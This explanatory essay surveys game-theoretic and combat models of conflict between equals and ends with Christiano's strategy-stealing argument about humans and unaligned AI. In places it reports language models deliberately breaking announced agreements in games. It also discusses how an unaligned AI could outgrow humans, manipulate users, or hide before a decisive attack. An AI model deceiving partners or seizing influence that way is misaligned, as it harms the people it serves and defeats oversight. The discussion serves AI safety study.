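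The hobbyist also ran 16 games between four copies of Gemini. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), the alliance bank disappeared and the copies mostly talked about taking turns fairly, mentioning "rotation" 377 times. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but identical players would win equally often without cooperating if no seat has an advantage. The game has no draws, so three of the four equal players still lost in each game.

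Later, members of the public played against three models at a time. A longer version of the same write-up reports that humans won 88.4% of 605 completed games. The author blames infighting, since 86% of the models' captures were against another model. But two of each model's three opponents were models, so about 67% of captures would have been against another model by chance. The author also attributes Qwen's relative success, winning 9.4% of games, to humans leaving it alone, since only 3.9% of the humans' captures were against it. But Qwen filled just 6% of the models' seats in the line-ups listed, so humans spared it much less than the 3.9% suggests.

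Language models also break agreements deliberately in other games. In the experiments in *When Agents Lie*, models made a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the actions that broke an announcement were already in the private plan. The rate of deception changed with the game and the other players, so it was not a fixed trait of each model.

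Measuring how well particular models work together has been harder. *Game Arena* (2026) tried to rank all 28 pairs from eight models at Werewolf, a game in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the majority. Nearly half of the comparisons between pairs had no data, and the rankings were inconclusive. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) cites a survey that calls the theory of coalitions "underexplored" in work on language models.

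### Choosing allies

The clearest evidence on how equals choose partners comes from an experiment with people. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had groups of three divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle a round by agreeing on a split for ten seconds. All 2,234 participants were human, but some were presented to their opponents as AI.

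In mixed groups, players shown as AI earned about 18% less per round than players shown as human (£0.725 against £0.879). Other players left them out of more agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. When players shown as human faced one opponent of each kind, they made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the opponent shown as human. The earnings gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. The experiment used one online sample in the United States, and it is unclear from the analysis whether more players of one kind dropped out.

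People included all three players in 57.8% of agreements across all the groups, although any two could have kept everything by majority vote. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) found that divisions among three players were more equal when bargaining could last more rounds. It suggests that the player making an offer found it harder to identify and exploit a partner in a weak position. If people share partly because the bargaining is difficult, more capable bargainers may share less.

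In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the rules gave every player the same power and the label had nothing to do with skill, but the label still affected which players joined together and what they received. When equal players meet in a game of this kind, the result depends on which of them become allies, and neither the rules nor the players' ability determines that.

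## Mathematical models of combat between equal commanders

Analysts have built simplified models of battle that they can solve much as they would a game. Some count only units and weapons and leave out the commanders. Others let two commanders choose what to do and assume that both choose perfectly. In both kinds, neither side can win through better command, so the outcome depends on other factors.

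### Lanchester's square law

The best-known model comes from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it in a series of articles in 1914. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose Ann has A units and Ben has B. Each of Ann's units destroys a enemy units per hour, and each of Ben's destroys b. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

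dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives:

aA² − bB² = constant

If aA² − bB² is positive at the start, it stays positive, so Ann's force cannot reach zero before Ben's and she wins. If it is negative, Ben wins. Fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, which is why the result is called the square law.

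Suppose the weapons are equally good and Ann has 1,000 units against Ben's 800. Since 1,000² − 800² = 600², Ann has 600 units left when Ben has none, having lost 400. The table shows how a modest lead grows when the battle is fought in rounds and each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per round.

| Round | Ann's units | Ben's units | Ann's units for each of Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1,000 | 800 | 1.3 |
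| 2 | 850 | 608 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 737 | 444 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 655 | 301 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 602 | 173 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 573 | 54 | 10.5 |

Each loss reduces a side's return fire, and the side with fewer units loses a larger share of them in every round. Ann finishes with about 568 units rather than 600, because all of Ben's units fire in each round before any drop out.

### Concentrating force

Under the square law, a commander gains by bringing her whole force against part of the enemy's. If Ben's 800 units arrive as two groups of 400, Ann has about 917 of her 1,000 units left after the first fight and 825 after the second. Ben's units destroy only about 175 of hers, whereas the same 800 units would destroy 400 if they fought together.

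Dividing the enemy can also reverse the result. In MacKay's example, Ann has twice as many units as Ben, but each of his is three times as effective. In a single battle, Ann's strength is 4 and Ben's is 3, so she wins. If Ben can fight her two halves one after the other, each half has a strength of only 1, and he beats both with 58% of his units left.

The law also implies that a side outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to be equal. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that even this is not enough to win, because when the two strengths are exactly equal, both forces shrink towards zero together and neither ever defeats the other. The same is true of two identical forces, so the model's equivalent of a draw is the destruction of both.

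A small accident is enough to break this balance. The American naval officer J. V. Chase derived the same law in 1902, in a paper that remained classified until 1972. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) quotes Chase's example of two fleets of eight identical ships. One ship is temporarily blocked from the fight, so eight ships fight seven. The eight destroy the seven and have the equivalent of √15, or about 3.9, ships left. They then destroy the last ship and finish with √14, or about 3.7, almost half their original strength.

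Chase's version separates a ship's guns from its staying power, the number of hits it can take before it has to stop fighting. This splits the factor of four into two factors of two, so to match twice as many ships, each ship needs to hit twice as hard and survive twice as many hits. Chase doubted that a ship of twice the size could be twice as hard to disable, since it would also be a larger target.

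### The linear law

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle. If the battle is a series of one-on-one duels, the extra units have to wait their turn. Equally good units win half their duels, so on average each side loses one unit for every one it kills. When 1,000 fight 800, the larger side has about 200 survivors.

Artillery firing blindly into an area produces the same result for a different reason. The number of units hit depends on how many guns are firing and on how many targets are in the area, so the two rates are:

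dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other cancels AB and shows that aA − bB stays constant. Fighting strength in this model is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, not by numbers squared.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when 1,000 fight 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Survivors when the 800 come as two groups of 400 | 825 | 200 |
| Effectiveness needed to match twice the numbers | 4 times | 2 times |

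Dividing the enemy gives no advantage under the linear law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) adds that a few extra soldiers can make up for poor fighting skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the linear law describes ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law describes direct fire. The two sides may also fight under different conditions, as in the ambush model in *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), where one side aims at visible targets while the other fires into the area where it thinks the enemy is hiding.

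Aimed fire doesn't guarantee the square law either. In MacKay's example, Ann has 1,000 units and Ben has 100, each fifty times as effective as one of hers. Under the square law, Ann's strength is twice Ben's. But if only one of her units at a time can engage each of his, most of her force is idle, while his units have plenty of targets. By the time Ben has lost half his units, Ann has only 82 left, and he goes on to win. Which law applies therefore matters as much as the size of the forces. MacKay concedes that neither law fits the records of real battles well.

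### Missile salvos

Lanchester's equations describe many small shots that each do a little damage. A modern warship may instead fire a few missiles at once, any of which can disable a ship. For such battles, Hughes, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed a model in which fleets exchange whole salvos and try to shoot down the missiles coming at them:

ships lost = (accurate missiles fired at the fleet − missiles it shoots down) / hits needed to disable one ship

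In a salvo model, a fleet's losses cannot be negative or exceed its size. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) gives an example with two fleets of six identical ships. Each ship fires four missiles, shoots down two and takes two hits to disable. If both fleets fire at once, each shoots down 12 of the 24 missiles fired at it, and the other 12 disable all six of its ships in a single exchange.

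The next table changes only how many missiles each ship can shoot down, and who fires first.

| Missiles each ship shoots down | Both fire at once | Ann fires first |
|---|---|---|
| two, on both sides | both fleets destroyed | Ann loses nothing, Ben's fleet destroyed |
| three on Ann's side, two on Ben's | Ann keeps three ships, Ben's fleet destroyed | Ann loses nothing, Ben's fleet destroyed |
| three, on both sides | three ships left on each side | Ann loses nothing and destroys Ben's fleet with her second salvo |
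| four, on both sides | no losses | no losses |

Adding two interceptions per ship changes the result from total destruction to no losses. The outcome in the second row is especially sensitive to who fires first. Ann's ships have the better defence, but if Ben fires first, he disables three of them. The other three can launch only 12 missiles, which Ben's fleet shoots down, and his second salvo destroys those three ships. Ben wins without losing a ship, although he would have lost his whole fleet if both had fired at once.

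Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, calls a battle stable if the side with the greater combat potential keeps winning. Battles become less stable as more missiles get through relative to the number of hits the fleet can take. Hughes names weak staying power as the likely root cause of instability.

His example with aircraft carriers shows how this affects a larger force. Suppose one carrier's aircraft can disable one enemy carrier per strike, which he found to be roughly true in the Pacific in 1942. Ann has three carriers and Ben has two. If Ann strikes first, she disables both of his and loses none. If both strike at once, she wins but has only one left. If Ben strikes first, Ann has one carrier against his two and loses. Under continuous gunfire, she would have won, losing about three-quarters of one ship. Finding the enemy first is therefore much more important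 in salvo combat than in a gun battle.

Having more ships still helps. If Ann has twice as many ships as Ben, each of Ben's ships needs twice the missiles, defences and staying power of one of Ann's for the two fleets to be evenly matched. When Hughes varied the other qualities, none was consistently the most valuable, because the best one to improve depended on all the others.

The basic model also leaves out luck. Armstrong lets the number of working missiles, successful interceptions and damage per hit vary at random, while keeping the averages in his example the same. By his approximation, each fleet is completely disabled about 54% of the time. If the two identical fleets' luck is independent, exactly one of them is completely disabled in about half of the exchanges, even though the average result is that both are completely disabled. Armstrong concludes that the stronger side should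 seek battles with little uncertainty and the weaker side should seek as much uncertainty as possible.

### Colonel Blotto

The commanders in these models make no decisions once the fighting starts. In Colonel Blotto, the battlefield game described earlier, their only decision is where to send their soldiers.

A predictable commander does badly even with equal forces. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 soldiers to divide among ten fields, and Ben knows that Ann will send ten to each. He can leave one field empty, send 11 to each of the other nine, and win those nine.

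Mathematicians solved the game for equal forces by 1950, according to *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019). The economist Brian Roberson solved it for unequal forces in 2006, for three or more fields of equal value. If the weaker side has W soldiers, the stronger side has S, and there are enough fields, the weaker side can expect to win this share of them:

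W / (2S)

A side with 80% of its rival's soldiers expects to win 40% of the fields if there are at least three. This minimum comes from the condition that W/S is at least 2/n, where W and S are the weaker and stronger sides' numbers of soldiers and n is the number of fields.

An example with ten fields shows where the formula comes from. Ann has 100 soldiers and Ben has 80. Ann sends a random number between 0 and 20 to each field, with every number equally likely, which averages ten. If Ben sends x soldiers to a field, up to 20, he wins it with probability x/20. Each of his soldiers therefore adds one-twentieth of a field, so his 80 soldiers win four fields on average however he divides them.

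Ben can also guarantee four fields. He leaves each field empty with probability one-fifth and otherwise sends a random number between 0 and 20, as Ann does. He contests eight fields on average and wins half of those. Giving up some fields lets him fight for the others on equal terms.

The amounts each side sends must also add up to its total, so the choices for different fields cannot be independent. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty that Roberson overcame. It also covers a simpler version, the General Lotto game, in which the amounts have to add up to the total only on average.

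The weaker side does much better in Blotto than in a single Lanchester battle. Under the square law, a force of 800 fighting 1,000 ends with nothing, but in Blotto it wins 40% of the fields, because the stronger side cannot be sure of having more soldiers in the right places. But if Ben has less than a tenth of Ann's soldiers in the ten-field game, Ann can send more to every field than he has in total, and he wins nothing.

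These results do not cover every version of the game. According to the 2019 paper, the general problem with unequal forces and fields of different values is open. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) studies soldiers that cannot be divided. If the stronger side has 100 soldiers and there are ten fields, its main formulas apply when the weaker side has at most ten or at least 18.

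### Pursuit games

In the 1950s, the mathematician Rufus Isaacs began studying games in which one player chases another. As *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) explains, the pursuer can force a capture from some starting positions whatever the evader does, while the evader can escape from the others. If both play perfectly, the result depends on the starting position and on how the players can move.

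In the simplest case, the players can turn instantly. Suppose Ann runs twice as fast as Ben, who is 30 metres away from her and wants to reach a long, straight fence directly behind him. The points Ben can reach before Ann lie inside a circle, called an Apollonius circle, that extends 30 metres behind him. If the fence is 25 metres behind him, he escapes, and if it is 40 metres behind him, Ann catches him. If Ann were only one and a half times as fast, the circle would extend 60 metres behind him and he would reach the farther fence too. *Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* (2023) uses such regions to determine when a team of pursuers can keep an evader away from a goal.

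Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty, unlimited car park. The car is faster but cannot turn sharply, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

Suppose Ann's car has a minimum turning radius of ten metres and Ben runs at half its speed. Ben waits until the car is five metres in front of him, then runs at right angles to its path. Ann turns after him as sharply as she can. By the time she draws level, the car has turned 30 degrees and moved 1.34 metres sideways, while Ben has run 2.62 metres, leaving a gap of 1.28 metres. If the car has to come within one metre to hit him, he survives and can do the same when Ann comes round again. If it can hit him from 1.5 metres away, no dodge works.

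More generally, let μ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. He can escape indefinitely from a suitable starting position only if the car's reach, divided by its turning radius, is less than:

√(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1

The table gives this limit for a car with a turning radius of ten metres.

| Pedestrian's speed as a share of the car's | Longest reach he can evade |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.31 m |
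| 50% | 1.28 m |
| 75% | 2.97 m |
| 90% | 4.44 m |

Even when the car's reach is below the limit, Ben is in danger in a narrow region in front of the car. On a map that moves with the car and keeps it facing up, two curves start at the edge of the car's reach, one on each side, and bend forward until they meet in front of it. Ben can always escape from outside this region, but inside it he is too close to get out of the way in time. Isaacs called the boundary a barrier. According to *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2025), neither player can force the game across it if the other plays perfectly. If the reach is above the limit, the curves never meet and Ann can hit Ben from any starting position, though she may first have to drive away to gain room to turn.

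The barrier remains even when the players are equally fast. In *Minimum-Time Escape from the Conic Field of View of a Reeds-Shepp Pursuer* (2026), a pursuer tries to keep an evader within a cone-shaped field of view. When both have the same speed, the evader can escape from some positions, while the pursuer can hold them in view indefinitely from others. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) computes a closed barrier for a chase between two cars with similar speeds and turning circles. Two equal drivers can therefore get opposite results from slightly different starting positions.

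### Skill as an assumption

All of these models fix the commanders' skill in advance. Blotto and the pursuit games assume that both sides play perfectly. In Lanchester's equations, each side's effectiveness is a single number that covers weapons, training and everything else that affects how quickly it destroys the enemy. This number stays the same throughout the battle, and no reinforcements arrive.

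The models also take as given much of what a good commander does. The square law gives the result if Ben fights Ann's halves separately, but not whether he can. The salvo model gives the value of firing first, but not which side will find the enemy first, which depends partly on the people searching. Hughes's fuller version has a multiplier for each side's skill and another for its scouting, both between 0 and 1. The basic model sets all of them to 1.

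Suppose that Ben's crews in Armstrong's example are poorly trained and achieve only 75% of what their ships can do. Each ship then fires three accurate missiles instead of four and shoots down 1.5 instead of two. If both fleets fire at once, Ann keeps three ships and Ben loses all six, the same result as when the crews were equally good and each of Ann's ships could shoot down one more missile. The result alone doesn't show whether Ann had better crews or better ships, so a model that assumes equal skill and fits the result is no evidence that the commanders were equal.

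## Tests of combat models against battle records

Researchers can test Lanchester's equations only against battles with daily records of each side's strength and losses, and few such records exist. Most of the work therefore concerns a handful of battles from the Second World War. To compare the laws, researchers usually write them in one general form, which Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, fitted to data:

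Ann's losses per day = b × B^p × A^q

A and B are the numbers of Ann's and Ben's units, b is the effectiveness of each of Ben's units, and the exponents p and q depend on the law. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, so Ann's losses depend only on Ben's numbers. The linear law has both exponents equal to 1. The logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1, so Ann's losses depend only on her own numbers. This might happen if most losses came from disease, for example.

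### Iwo Jima

The best-known successful test is Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), which used the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The Americans began with 54,000 troops, and 6,000 more arrived on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. The 21,500 Japanese defenders fought until almost none were left.

Engel first divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the American daily strengths, about two million soldier-days, and found that each American put an average of 0.0106 Japanese soldiers out of action per day. He used this rate to estimate how many defenders remained each day, then calculated in the same way that each defender put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, about five times the American rate. With these two rates, the square law closely matched the number of Americans still fighting. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's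 Law"*, found that the law also fitted revised data well.

Engel judged the match by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, measured it with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for (1 is a perfect fit). He also tried the other laws and more than 10,000 pairs of exponents. The table gives his results and, for comparison, the R² of a model in which the Americans lose their actual average of 580 troops every day.

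| Model | p | q | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 1 | 0 | 0.994 |
| Linear law | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 0.941 |
| Best pair of exponents | 1.05 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Same loss every day | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The square law fits best of the three, but a model that ignores both sides' numbers fits better than the linear law, because all the models include the known reinforcements, which account for much of the rise and fall in American strength. A wide range of other exponents also gave an R² above 0.99. Nobody recorded the Japanese losses day by day, so each model only has to match the Japanese numbers at the beginning and the end.

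### The Ardennes and Kursk

Records covering both sides became available much later, for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk in 1943. For the Ardennes, Bracken combined each side's tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and soldiers into a single measure of strength and allowed for which side was attacking. He found that the linear law best fitted the data from ten days of the campaign.

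Other researchers reached different conclusions from the same campaign. Dean Hartley used all 32 days of data, left out the allowance for attacking, and found that the losses followed a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), added air sorties and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits. In his best model, a side's losses did not depend on the enemy's numbers. Chen and Chu, in *Applying Lanchester's linear law to model the Ardennes campaign* (2001), kept the linear law and improved on Bracken's fit by estimating when each side switched between attack and defence.

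*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explains why these results disagree. Many combinations of exponents fit the data about equally well, so small changes in the data or the fitting method can change which one fits best. None of the three basic laws fitted either battle particularly well, and none consistently fitted better than the others.

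One reason is that the two sides' numbers often rise and fall together. Suppose Ben always has 80% as many units as Ann. Under the square law, Ann loses b × 0.8A units per day. Under the logarithmic law, with an effectiveness of 0.8b, she loses the same number. No amount of data from such a battle could show which law is right, even though her losses depend on Ben's numbers under the square law and on her own under the logarithmic law.

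Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found a correlation of 0.6 between German and Soviet numbers over the 14 days of the Kursk data. They also list earlier studies' fits of the linear, logarithmic and square Lanchester laws, which had an R² of around 0.3 in the Ardennes and 0.1 at Kursk with combined measures of strength. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, obtained much better fits at Kursk by counting only the troops who were fighting on each day, with an R² of 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law.

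Lucas and Dinges then divided the battle into four phases, according to whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, resisting a counterattack or withdrawing. All three laws reached an R² of about 0.8, as did a model that ignored the size of the armies and predicted the average losses of each phase. The type of fighting was therefore more useful for predicting losses than the number of soldiers each side had that day.

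Pincombe and colleagues tested the laws differently, by comparing the ratio of the two sides' losses with the ratio of their numbers. Under the square law, a side that becomes relatively larger should suffer relatively smaller losses. But at Kursk, on days when the Soviets had more soldiers for each German, they also tended to lose more for each German lost. The correlation between the two ratios was 0.70.

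A possible explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, so that expected losses determine troop numbers. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this makes either the square or the linear law tenable, since their ratio test supported neither. They did find a correlation of 0.89 between Soviet losses and the amount of German small-arms ammunition used multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, which looks like the linear law. But Lanchester's equations assume that a larger force fires more, and for most of the battle the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were present.

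The Dupuy Institute, which built the Kursk database, concludes in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) that the equations failed the test in both battles.

### The Battle of Britain

Lanchester was writing about aircraft, so the air battle over Britain in 1940 is closer to what he had in mind. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted the general form to daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October. British losses grew roughly as the 1.2 power of the number of German sorties, close to the square law, and German losses grew as the 0.9 power, close to the logarithmic law. Under this fit, doubling the number of German sorties would multiply British losses by 2.3 and German losses by 1.9.

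The two sides' losses followed different laws, and both depended more on German sorties than on British ones. The Germans decided when to raid and with how many aircraft, so their sorties may have determined how much fighting there was. The fit was better for British losses than for German ones, and better before 15 September than afterwards, when losses fell sharply as a share of sorties.

These results bear on the "Big Wing", a disputed British plan to gather fighters into large formations before attacking. The ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces, and days with more sorties tended to favour the Germans, although the square law seems to favour the plan. *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer* concludes that massing appeared to be the wrong choice for the British, because large battles slightly favoured their opponents.

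### Why a good fit is not a forecast

All of these studies estimated each side's effectiveness after the fact, from the battle's losses. Engel's model of Iwo Jima takes its two rates from both sides' total losses, so it is bound to end near the right numbers and is tested only by how well it matches the numbers during the battle.

If a planner had known both sides' numbers before the landing on Iwo Jima but assumed that their soldiers were equally effective, the square law would have predicted a loss of about 4,500 of the 54,000 Americans, even without reinforcements. The actual American losses were almost 21,000. To forecast them, the planner would have had to know in advance that each defender would be five times as effective as each attacker. Stymfal also describes the battle as an extremely rare type, with continuous fighting to the death, no change of attacker and no decisive manoeuvres,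 so attrition rates from Iwo Jima may be a poor guide to other battles.

The rates may also change during a battle. Stymfal calculated the defenders' effectiveness separately for each day and found that it varied widely. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War, and the data did not fit a single constant rate. Dividing the campaign into three periods did not improve the fit enough. They concluded that the square law was neither proved nor disproved as a general law of attrition.

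### Numbers, skill and victory

A combat model can predict the winner correctly even if it gets daily losses wrong. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle reports that the standard measures of states' military capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) reports that he sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, meaning how armies use their troops and weapons. According to a 2005 review of the book, he argues that force employment matters as much as the size of forces and the quality of their technology.

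Biddle's explanation centres on what he calls the modern system, which includes cover, concealment, dispersal and small units that can move independently while others suppress the enemy. These methods expose fewer soldiers to fire, and an army that has not mastered them may lose its advantage in numbers before it can use it. Biddle argues that as weapons became deadlier, the gap widened between armies that could use the system and those that could not, but outcomes between two armies that both used it changed little.

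In *The Poverty of Statistics*, Ludvík looked at nine wars between great powers over 160 years. The state that spent more on its military before the war won six, and the state with the larger peacetime army won four. Nine wars are too few to support firm conclusions. If spending had no effect, the bigger spender would still win six or more of nine wars about a quarter of the time. If the bigger spender had a 75% chance of winning each war, it would win six or fewer about 40% of the time.

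Other researchers defend material strength as an explanation of military success. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and military capability and found that relative military capability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. Beckley argues in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that economic development is the main source of military effectiveness, and he questions studies that instead credit democracy, Western culture, education and good relations between soldiers and politicians.

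These findings conflict less than they seem to. Richer countries can afford better training as well as better equipment, so economic development may partly measure skill. The sample of wars is also biased, because a weak state that expects to lose will often give in without fighting. This removes many of the cases in which numbers would have predicted the winner correctly. One difficulty with Biddle's alternative is that an army's skill is hard to measure before it fights.

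### Battles between equal commanders

None of the battles above isolates the effect of numbers between equally skilled commanders. The fivefold difference at Iwo Jima is the combined effect of the Japanese troops' skill, months of preparation, rough terrain and the decision to stay underground rather than counterattack, and the data don't separate these causes. Kursk and the Ardennes have the same problem, and each side also switched between attack and defence. Biddle's comparison of armies that both used the modern system comes closer, but armies that use the same methods can still have commanders of different ability.

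Mock battles give researchers more control than real ones. Johnson (1989) tested the square law against engagements at the US Army's National Training Center, where units practise against an opposing force, and suggested an exponential law instead. The units still had human commanders, whose skill varied.

In 2015, Marius Stanescu, Nicolas Barriga and Michael Buro used a Lanchester model to predict the results of fights in the computer game StarCraft, where the rules fix how much damage each unit can inflict and absorb. They estimated the strength of each type of unit from earlier battles and used the model to help a program decide whether to attack or retreat. But such estimates also depend on how well the players handled their units, so they may not hold for better players.

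Testing how much numbers matter between equal commanders would require something like the paired games of engine chess, with the same forces fighting repeatedly under the same commanders and only their numbers changing. Real battles happen only once, so no one can refight Iwo Jima with the commanders exchanged to see how much of the defenders' advantage remains.

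## The argument that equally capable AIs would cancel out

People who expect equally capable AI systems to offset each other rely on argument rather than experiment, because nobody can refight a war with the commanders exchanged. The best-known argument comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2019, he considered a world in which unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people want, control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. He suggested that people might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to serve human purposes, on average.

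Christiano starts from Taylor's result about coalitions, dividing the humans into 99 groups that each have as many resources as the AI. The result carries over only if each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption: for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, humans with similar resources have a comparable plan that gains them about as much flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

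An average of 99% could mean that humans are certain to keep 99% of the influence, or that they have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing it all. Two equal AI systems would each expect half the influence, whether they divide it peacefully or fight until one destroys the other, with each equally likely to win. The assumption therefore doesn't imply a stalemate, just as an even score between two copies of an engine doesn't imply that their games are draws.

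### What has to be true

Christiano expects the long-run outcome to depend mainly on how much influence each set of values has, because present decisions barely change what is physically possible. Colonising space a few decades sooner, for example, makes little difference over billions of years. Influence is then roughly a fixed total that competitors divide among themselves.

Most ways of gathering resources seem easy to copy. If an unaligned AI can make money, an aligned one can do the same for its owner. But some strategies work only for the majority. A group that prefers to cooperate with people who share its values gains more when there are many such people, so a minority cannot copy the majority's advantage.

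The last requirement is that humans and their AI systems do as well with each unit of resources as the unaligned AI does. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this with a $1 million investment fund that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine equal funds that each invest as the competitor does, which should preserve its 90% share. But if the competitor's money triples each year while the original fund's only doubles, the competitor eventually owns nearly everything.

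Even small differences in growth rates matter if they last. The table shows how long an AI that starts with 1% of all resources takes to reach half, depending on how much faster its resources grow each year than the humans' do.

| AI's yearly advantage | Years until it holds half |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
| 50% (tripling against doubling) | 11 |

Nash's strategy-stealing argument for Hex concerns the order of moves and does not cover games in which one player has 99 times the other's resources.

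Neither idea requires anyone to watch the opponent and imitate its moves. Some readers objected that a gunslinger who copies "shoot first" after his opponent has fired is already dead. Christiano answers that the aligned AI could find an equally good plan in advance by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its own. This does not help if the unaligned AI can hide until it is ready to kill nearly everyone in a single attack, because the humans may have an equally effective weapon but not know that they have an enemy.

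### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to true that people can treat it as a default and study how it fails. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

| Exception | What humans may be unable to match | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | people can build capable AI, but not AI that serves them | the most important exception |
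| Changing generations | later generations may want different things | much less worrying than other changes in values |
| Institutions | organisations with certain goals, such as short-term targets, may be more effective | a real problem, but smaller than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | a rival can threaten people with plagues or ruined ecosystems | storing people and reviving them later is a workable last resort |
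| Manipulation | a rival can change what people ask their AI to do | isolation would work, but people may refuse it |
| Uneven persuasion | some values spread more easily than others | matters more than fragility, because it arises before AI is powerful |
| Bargaining | a minority may make threats that a majority cannot copy | no strong view, but possibly serious |
| Recklessness | some agents don't mind risking the world's destruction | probably minor |
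| Coordination | AIs with clearly defined goals may cooperate more easily | probably minor |
| Simulations | some of humanity's influence may come through simulated civilisations | no obvious reason for the assumption to fail |
| Other preferences | people also spend resources on the present | a one-time loss of influence |

Some readers found this list a useful guide to the problems that people need to solve, while others thought it showed that the assumption is mostly false.

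### Copying a strategy without equally good AI

The assumption can hold even if humans are weak. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Similarly, human values might still do well after human workers became uncompetitive, if capable AI systems worked faithfully on people's behalf.

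If nobody can build such systems, the assumption fails. Someone who wants a universe full of paperclips could succeed by building a very capable AI with the same goal, but nobody with other goals could use that strategy.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, argued that the problem remains even with an AI that tries to be helpful. Christiano favoured corrigible AI, which lets people correct it and keeps them in control. Wei Dai replied that if such an AI respects its users' mistakes, it will do worse than a rival that plans directly for its own goals, especially if the rival exploits those mistakes. People also can't adopt a strategy they can't understand.

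Christiano answered that the AI would not need detailed instructions. A user could ask it to make money and keep him in control of the company, or to gain influence for him to use later. It would learn from an even smarter AI that knew everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources will be useful. So if the user understands that rivals are collecting something valuable, he will want his own AI to collect it too.

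Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may realise that his opponent is getting better positions, but he can't do anything about it unless he lets his own program choose every move. They did not settle the disagreement. Handing over the decisions is safe in chess because the rules define winning, but a user who hands over his affairs has to trust that the AI has understood what he wants.

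*A Rough Perspective* adds that people may understand a strategy and still be unable to use it. Someone who knows that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, examines a huge number of possible continuations cannot do so mentally. The essay suggests that studying how AI systems work internally could help people learn their strategies in enough detail to use them.

### Fragile and impatient people

An aligned AI has to keep people alive and find out what they want, while a rival that only maximizes paperclips does not. Christiano notes that asymmetries could also favor the aligned AI, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be easier to attack than people.

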